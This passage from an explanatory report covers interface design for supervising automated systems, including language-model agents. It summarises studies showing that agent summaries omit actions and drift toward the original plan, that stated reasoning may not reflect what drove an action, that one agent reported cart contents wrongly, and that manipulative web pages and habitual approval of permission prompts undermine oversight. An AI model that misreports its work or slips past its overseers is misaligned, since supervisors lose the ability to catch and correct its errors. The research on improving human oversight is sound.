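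These conditions favoured graded alerts because faults were far more common than in safety-critical work and one click removed all doubt. Wiczorek and Manzey also describe less favourable findings. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) tested just four participants and found a benefit only under high workload, although Bustamante (2008) found one under low workload too. Neither Sorkin's team nor Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that graded alerts improved performance on the other task.

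### What alerts leave out

An alert can reach an operator who isn't looking at the relevant part of the map, which an ordinary continuous display can't do. But alerts cover only the conditions that designers thought to monitor. Stanton (1994) cites the psychologist James Reason's view that incidents may start in familiar ways but rarely develop predictably. If an ageing battery drained too fast, the route line on the map would get shorter even if nobody had written an alert for old batteries. With only the wind alert, the operator would hear nothing and might take the silence to mean the drone was healthy.

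At Milford Haven, operators had plenty of alarms but no good picture of the plant. The failings listed in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* include control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process and a control system that showed a shut valve as open.

Alerts also usually arrive without the history that led to them. If drone 4's wind gap jumped to 12 in a second, the sensor has probably broken. If it grew over an hour, ice or dirt may be building up, and the other drones could soon have the same problem. The bars would have shown her which had happened if she had been watching. Drivers in Seppelt and Lee's experiment also took over earlier with continuous information than with warnings. Adding a small graph of the last hour to the alert would recover some of the history, but it would give her more to read.

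Peripheral cues, such as the brightening screen edge, can also reduce the cost of an interruption. Sarter (2005) recommends peripheral access for interruptions, drawing on criteria by Woods (1995) for signals that people can evaluate without leaving their current task. If the operator could judge the glow with a glance that costs 20 cents, instead of an interruption that costs $10, the threshold for alerting her would fall from a 0.5% chance of a fault to 0.01%. The software could then alert her on much weaker evidence, provided the glow stayed rare enough for her to notice it.

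## Language-model agents whose reasoning is running text

Drone 4's designers had to choose which readings and reasons to put on the map. An agent built on a language model, a program trained to produce text, writes out its plans, reasons and results in sentences as it works, so its operator can easily get too much to read. Examples include coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files and run commands, and computer-use agents such as Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which click and type in a web browser.

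Suppose an operator supervises six language-model agents that are rebooking containers after a storm closed a port. One customer has written that his goods must be in Hamburg by 12 June. Agent 4 misreads this as the departure deadline and finds a cheap ship that leaves on 11 June and arrives on the 15th. Current products give the operator several ways to discover the mistake.

| What she sees | Example | Route |
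|---|---|---|
| Streamed log | Lines that appear as the agent works, such as "searching ships to Hamburg" | Push |
| Collapsed reasoning trace | "Thought for 40 seconds", which opens to show the full text | Pull, apart from the one visible line |
| Summary | "Rebooked 14 containers, all within budget" | Push, after the event |
| Plan to approve | A list of steps, which the agent won't start until she agrees | Push, before the event |
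| Permission prompt | "Confirm this booking for €3,200?" | Alert |
| Question from the agent | "Is 12 June the departure date or the arrival date?" | Alert |

Unlike the drone's wind alert, a permission prompt appears for certain types of action, such as spending money, whether or not there is any sign of a fault. Nearly all prompts therefore concern harmless actions. An agent's question is closer to a true alert, because the agent asks when something is unclear. Microsoft describes a prerelease feature in which a computer-use agent contacts a named person when it needs confirmation or more information.

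### Why a log is harder to watch than a shape

Text can express things that an ecological display can't. Nobody could draw agent 4's mistake as two bars that fail to meet, but it appears in the log in plain words as "must leave by 12 June."

But the operator has to read those words, and she can't take in a page of text at a glance as she can a broken line. The meaning of each entry also depends on earlier ones. *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people look for errors in reasoning traces, reports that participants found long traces repetitive and badly structured, and lost track where the reasoning went back to correct an earlier step. Some focused on the initial plan, others on key assumptions or on repetition that might signal trouble.

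Omissions are also harder to see in text. On a map that shows a wind arrow for each drone, a missing arrow leaves a visible gap, but a log that leaves out the arrival date looks as complete as one that includes it.

### Six logs and one reader

Suppose each agent takes four actions a minute and writes 40 words about each, or 160 words a minute. The operator reads 240 words a minute and goes through all the entries in the order the agents write them. When the agents together write faster than she reads, she reaches an entry late:

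delay = t × (n × w ÷ s − 1)

Here t is how long the agents had been running when the entry appeared, n is the number of agents, w is the number of words each writes per minute, and s is her reading speed.

| Agents | Words written per minute | Share she can read | Delay for an entry written after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | All | None |
| 2 | 320 | 75% | 3 min 20 s |
| 4 | 640 | 38% | 16 min 40 s |
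| 6 | 960 | 25% | 30 min |

If agent 4 misreads the date ten minutes in, and the shipping line allows free cancellation for another 20 minutes, an operator who does nothing but read the reasoning of four agents reaches the entry with just over three minutes left. With six agents, she reaches it ten minutes too late.

The writing rates are invented, but real logs are long. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 actions, an average of about 65 per session, excluding sessions with none. At 40 words an action, an average session takes 11 minutes to read, and six take over an hour.

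Raw reasoning can be longer still. *ReTrace* (2025) cites a small model that generated an average of over 15,000 tokens (word fragments) per maths-related question. At three-quarters of a word per token, reading the reasoning behind one answer would take about 47 minutes.

### What the summary leaves out

Few operators will read an agent's full reasoning, so products shorten it. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any reasoning text, and half of the reasoning passages were 40 characters or shorter. Even a complete trace may not show what caused an action, because a model can write a plausible reason that did not affect its choice.

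The agents' closing summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the summary and asked it to reconstruct the types of action taken, it recovered about a fifth of the log. A low share is not a fault in itself, since summaries should leave out routine steps. But the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so an operator can't treat a thin summary as a sign of trouble.

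Summaries also resembled the agent's original plan more and more as its actions departed from that plan. Agent 4's operator might read a tidy account of what the agent had intended to do. A language model decided over half of the matches between summaries and actions, which weakens these measurements. When the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts on whether the log supported a claim, they agreed with only 55, so they drew no conclusion about how often summaries are false.

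### What people catch

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

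Many participants reviewed only the final answer, or checked further only if something in it looked unlikely. They described the trace as wordy and hard to return to after working on something else.

In a second study, 12 people judged finished tasks using three shorter displays, while the full trace was available in a side panel. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised those steps.

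The study also gives a rough estimate of how often people consult a full trace when they have a shorter version. They did so in 13% of reviews: eight times with the checklist, four with the flowchart and two with the linked text, out of about 36 reviews each. That is well below most of the rates at which people opened explanations in older systems. Participants had been told to look for mistakes, so everyday use may be lower. Anthropic's published usage figures cover approvals and interruptions but not how often people open a collapsed trace.

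The third study compared the ordinary display with one that combined the checklist and the trace. Twelve new participants took 230 seconds on average to identify a wrong answer with the combined display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Their accuracy barely changed, at 77% against 73%. When they missed an error, their confidence was higher with the combined display, at 4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks raised confidence, because they had based the ticks on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick.

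### Checking without finding

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects for which the researchers had results.

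| How far participants got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

More participants failed at choosing what to check than at any other step. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. These agents are easy to question, but a general question tends to get a general answer. In five cases, participants produced output that showed the defect but didn't recognise it, much like the pilots who looked at the wrong mode indication and did nothing.

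In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Eye tracking didn't reliably distinguish those who caught defects from those who missed them, but time spent did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also went longer without typing when they caught it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

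In another two of the six tasks, the tests failed visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the two. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

Developers in ordinary work have similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who said they had difficulty reviewing agents' code and treated test results as guarantees that it was correct. Developers who relied on test results in this way would have missed every one of Dissanayake's hidden defects.

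Researchers have also tried turning the text into pictures. The 18 participants in the *ReTrace* study understood reasoning better, and reported less workload, with a visual layout than with the raw text. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with errors in red. The user can return to an earlier point and start a new branch with added instructions. One of the red errors was a command the computer had rejected. Agent 4's booking would go through without an error, so the tool might not mark it in red.

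### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Some mistakes come from the web page the agent is using. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked consent box or terms hidden in small print. Twenty-two people each used eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's computer-use agent, Operator, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched recordings that showed the agent's plan as text beside its actions. They could pause a recording or skip the task, and letting the recording run counted as approval.

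Tang and colleagues report that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people avoided manipulation more often when supervising an agent. But in their printed rates, avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed the same in four and fell in two. For the pre-ticked box, it rose from 33% to 80%. Part of the gain may have come from the agent, since it was fairly careful and supervisors were approving its choices.

This took up supervisors' attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. Eight described switching between the text and the live actions, and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons, and one of them assumed the agent had chosen a product because it was the cheapest. A streamed plan can thus take as much attention as the page it describes without explaining the agent's choices.

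In tests without a supervisor, Operator stopped to ask for confirmation on five of the sites. Supervisors did worst on these same five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. A supervisor may therefore still make the wrong decision even when the agent asks at the right moment.

### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. As with overridden drug alerts, the rate alone doesn't prove that users approve out of habit, because most commands are probably safe.

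Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change, but the decline within sessions is what one would expect after repeated harmless prompts.

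Users treat plans differently and reject 39% of them. A plan arrives before any work starts, and the agent waits while the user reads it. Some rejections probably reflect taste rather than errors, but the figure suggests that people read plans. Agent 4's operator would be more likely to spot "must leave by 12 June" in a five-step plan than in her 60th prompt.

Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A separate classifier program checks each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent finds another way or asks the user. In the test, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that this is better than constant approvals but pointed out that 11% would still get through.

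Users can also interrupt the agent without being prompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts interruptions per turn, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

| Claude Code users | Let the agent run without any approvals | Interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% of sessions | 5% of turns |
| Experienced | Over 40% of sessions | About 9% of turns |

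Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a news site, stressed how little the interruptions had increased. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction. About 32% of all interruptions were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, these users interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The figures don't show how many errors went by without an interruption.

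Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and the gap widens as tasks get harder. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague request. When the agent asks, the operator doesn't have to notice the problem herself. This doesn't help with agent 4, which has no doubt about the date, so it doesn't ask. Anthropic used Claude to classify the stops, and cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

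The research institute Data & Society (2026) names timely intervention as one of four components of effective oversight, along with knowledge, observation and control. It argues that current approaches often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving users the authority or resources to supervise well. The freight operator has the authority to cancel agent 4's booking, but she has six logs to read and not enough time to find the mistake.

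## Overview on display, detail on request

In a layered design, a short overview is always visible and the details open on request. The freight operator's screen could show one line for each of her six agents, such as "Customer: must be in Hamburg by 12 June. Ship arrives 15 June", and open an agent's full log only when she clicked on its line. She could check all six lines in seconds, and agent 4's mistake would be in plain view.

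*ReTrace* follows a rule from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The tool's top level summarizes each phase of a model's reasoning in one sentence. One click opens the steps within a phase, and another opens the original text. Four experts who tried early versions all started with the summaries and opened only the parts they wanted. But a second language model writes the summaries, so they could omit an error in the original text.

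### Three layers and the links between them

An operator who supervises moving machines also needs alerts, because she may not be looking at the overview when something goes wrong.

| Layer | What it should hold | Example for drone 4 | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | The agent's state, its plan and the limits it is approaching | Planned route, actual track, and the point where the battery will run out | Select a route line that stops short of its pad |
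| Alert | Dangers that designers foresaw and software can test for | "Wind reading doesn't match ground speed" | Click the alert to see the wind bars |
| On request | Full reasons, rejected options, raw data and history | Why the software rejected the river route | Ask a further question or give an order |

Links between layers save time. If one click on the label opens the full reason, access might take 12 seconds instead of the 45 in the earlier timing example. Opening and understanding the reason would then add 42 seconds to the 110 she needs when the label alone convinces her. The total of 152 seconds fits the three-minute budget.

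*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends layers of detail that users open themselves, especially for people who are tired or short of time. Its interviews and observations suggest that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. The label for drone 4 should therefore begin with "battery empty before arrival" and then mention the headwind.

### Does asking make people think?

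Even if operators seldom ask and answers often come too late, requests are still useful because a screen has limited room and nobody can foresee every question. Chiou and colleagues recommended robots that both volunteer explanations and answer questions. Having to ask for advice may also lead people to think about the problem first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Each participant worked under two different conditions. Some had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The remaining three designs tried to make people think before they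 accepted the advice:

- On demand: the advice appeared only when the participant clicked a button.
- Update: the participant made a choice, then saw the advice and could change it.
- Wait: the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The table combines the two designs with immediate advice, and the three that tried to make people think.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
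| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient and the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The think-first designs reduced over-reliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. The designs also brought no significant gain across all questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that asking works better than a 30-second wait.

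Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more.

The benefits were also uneven when Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, though this group liked these designs less than immediate advice. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

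The on-demand design withheld the AI's advice as well as its reasons, and every question required a decision from the participant. But Drone 4 turns towards the hills whether or not its operator decides anything, so hiding its route until she asked would take away her best chance of noticing the turn. The experiment is more relevant when the software waits for her, for example by asking her to choose between the river and the hills before it shows its own recommendation.

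### When people want more detail

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Before using the program, 74 people expected the coloured version to be more accurate. After using both, they were evenly split on which they preferred.

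Thirteen people complained that the colours distracted them, although NASA-TLX scores showed no difference in workload. About a quarter of those who preferred the meter alone believed that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same word-by-word calculation, and the simpler display had made the program seem more capable than it was.

*Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (Springer, 2019) examined when details are useful. In one experiment, with 41 people, the coloured words made the program seem more accurate to people who had been surprised by the meter's rating and less accurate to those who had agreed with it. In another, 53 people each wrote two texts, and the program paused three times during each to show the colours for as long as the writer wanted. People looked longest the first time, when most also said that their understanding improved. They also looked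 about 7% longer for each point of difference, on a scale from zero to three, between the meter's rating and their own judgement.

The colours appeared without users asking for them, so this experiment measured interest in details rather than willingness to request them. It still suggests that new users and surprised users find detail most useful. Drone 4's operator may be neither new nor surprised, since she has seen hundreds of sensible detours.

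In a smaller study by Springer and Whittaker, six students saw the colours only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One wanted to press it again for a further explanation. The researchers proposed that each press reveal more, starting with a sentence about the method, then the most influential words, then the rest, and finally how the developers collected the data.

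In a later article, Springer and Whittaker also suggest that users may benefit from simple initial feedback that hides potential errors. This may suit someone learning to use a mood meter, but a supervisor's job is to find the errors. Her overview should be simple but still show the quantities that would reveal a fault, such as the point where the battery runs out.

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports a test of step-by-step disclosure in which 32 people read about the data behind a property recommendation tool, then wrote a critique of the tool. They got either a summary or a detailed account, shown all at once or in steps. Those who got the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as much workload as those who got summaries. The detailed account shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than the summaries,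 which people found more comfortable. The result is tentative because each group was small, and writing a critique is less urgent than rescuing a drone.

### Explaining a ship's manoeuvre

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studied supervisors who had to approve a ship's plan to avoid a collision. The software gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for things such as collision risk, breaking navigation rules and leaving the planned course, and proposes the one with the lowest total. The researchers added contrastive explanations, which justified the proposal over an alternative by naming the penalty it reduced most. Each explanation appeared before the ship turned, because the software simulated the ship's movement a few seconds at a time until it found the first change of course.

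Suppose drone 4's software worked the same way. It gives the river route a penalty of 50 for wind and 10 for length, and the hill route 5 for wind and 25 for length. It picks the hills because their total is 30, compared with 60 for the river. The explanation would mention the wind, where the hills' penalty is 45 lower, but leave out the extra length, which is what drains the battery. A contrastive explanation shows only where the proposal is better, so the overview has to show its drawbacks.

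Four experienced marine officers each watched four recorded encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They generally rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the software, but were less sure that the explanations gave enough information for a decision. Their answers about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations also added to their workload. In one encounter with two other ships, three officers declined the proposal because they wanted to contact those ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke a navigation rule.

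The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear. One paid little attention to them in a simple encounter because the ship's path was clear enough. Another thought they could help, and even speed up reactions, when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose which alternative the software compared with its proposal. Jose and colleagues concluded that supervisors might do best with explanations on request, but they did not test this. The study also had no condition without explanations and did not measure performance.

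### A rule for sorting information

The following rule is a synthesis of the experiments and calculations so far, and no single study proposes it. It asks four questions about each item of information:

1. How short is the time budget?
2. Can designers foresee the need well enough for software to test for it?
3. Would the operator know to ask?
4. How much attention does showing it take?

An item can be left for the operator to request if she would know to ask for it and would have time to use the answer. Otherwise the system should provide it unasked. Items she can take in at a glance belong on the permanent display. Those that take longer should arrive as alerts, if software can test for the condition that makes them matter. Some items may qualify for both the display and an alert.

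| Item | Time budget | Need foreseeable? | Would she ask? | Attention | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route and actual track | 6 minutes | No, many faults could show here | No | A glance | Display |
| Where the battery will run out | 6 minutes | Yes | No | A glance | Display, with an alert if it is short of the pad |
| Reason for the detour, in a few words | 6 minutes | Yes, at every detour | Rarely | A glance | Display |
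| Wind reading that doesn't match ground speed | 6 minutes | Yes | No | Six sets of bars to compare | Alert that opens the bars |
| Why the software rejected the river | What remains of the 6 minutes | No | Yes, once suspicious | About 30 seconds | Request |
| The wind sensor's repair record | Until the next flight | No | Yes, after a wind alert | Several minutes | Request |

The answers depend on how much time she has. With three minutes, a typed question about the river could easily come too late, so the wind alert should include drone 2's calm reading. The battery alert will probably be false less often than the wind alert, because harmless detours rarely use up the whole charge.

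The rule doesn't work well for information that takes a long time to read, that the supervisor wouldn't ask about, and that software can't test for. Designers would have to find a simpler way to show it, or make the agent wait for the supervisor's approval before acting.

### If the overview lulls the operator

If the map looks normal, she may assume everything is fine. Displays can lead people to trust a system too much, as the E-meter's plain meter did, so an overview could make her less likely to open the details.

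Designers can reduce this risk by showing measurements instead of the agent's assessment of itself. A green "OK" beside drone 4 might depend on the faulty sensor, while the end of the route line depends on battery charge and distance. Designers could also make her think first on the few detours that matter most, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest for their own designs. For example, when a route line stops short of its pad, the software could ask her to choose a route before showing its reason. This would take her more time, and she might dislike it. To check whether the map is making her complacent, her employer could occasionally stage a fault, as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands among harmless ones.

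### If designers choose the wrong items

The six items in the table look well chosen because the example was built around a broken wind sensor. None of them is likely to reveal a loose parcel, and the operator would have no reason to ask about one.

The ship study illustrates this difficulty. The researchers picked the alternative manoeuvres in advance with advice from a marine officer, yet one participant said that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision and that alternatives with reduced speed were therefore unnecessary. The researchers also suspected that participants felt the lack of the radar plots, electronic charts and camera pictures they would normally have.

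Requests can help designers correct such choices. If operators keep asking drones for the same fact, that fact probably belongs on the map. If they ask for it only after the time budget has run out, it may need an alert. But a request log contains only the questions people thought to ask, so designers also have to study crashes and near misses for information that the operator needed and never requested, such as the fact that a parcel was loose.
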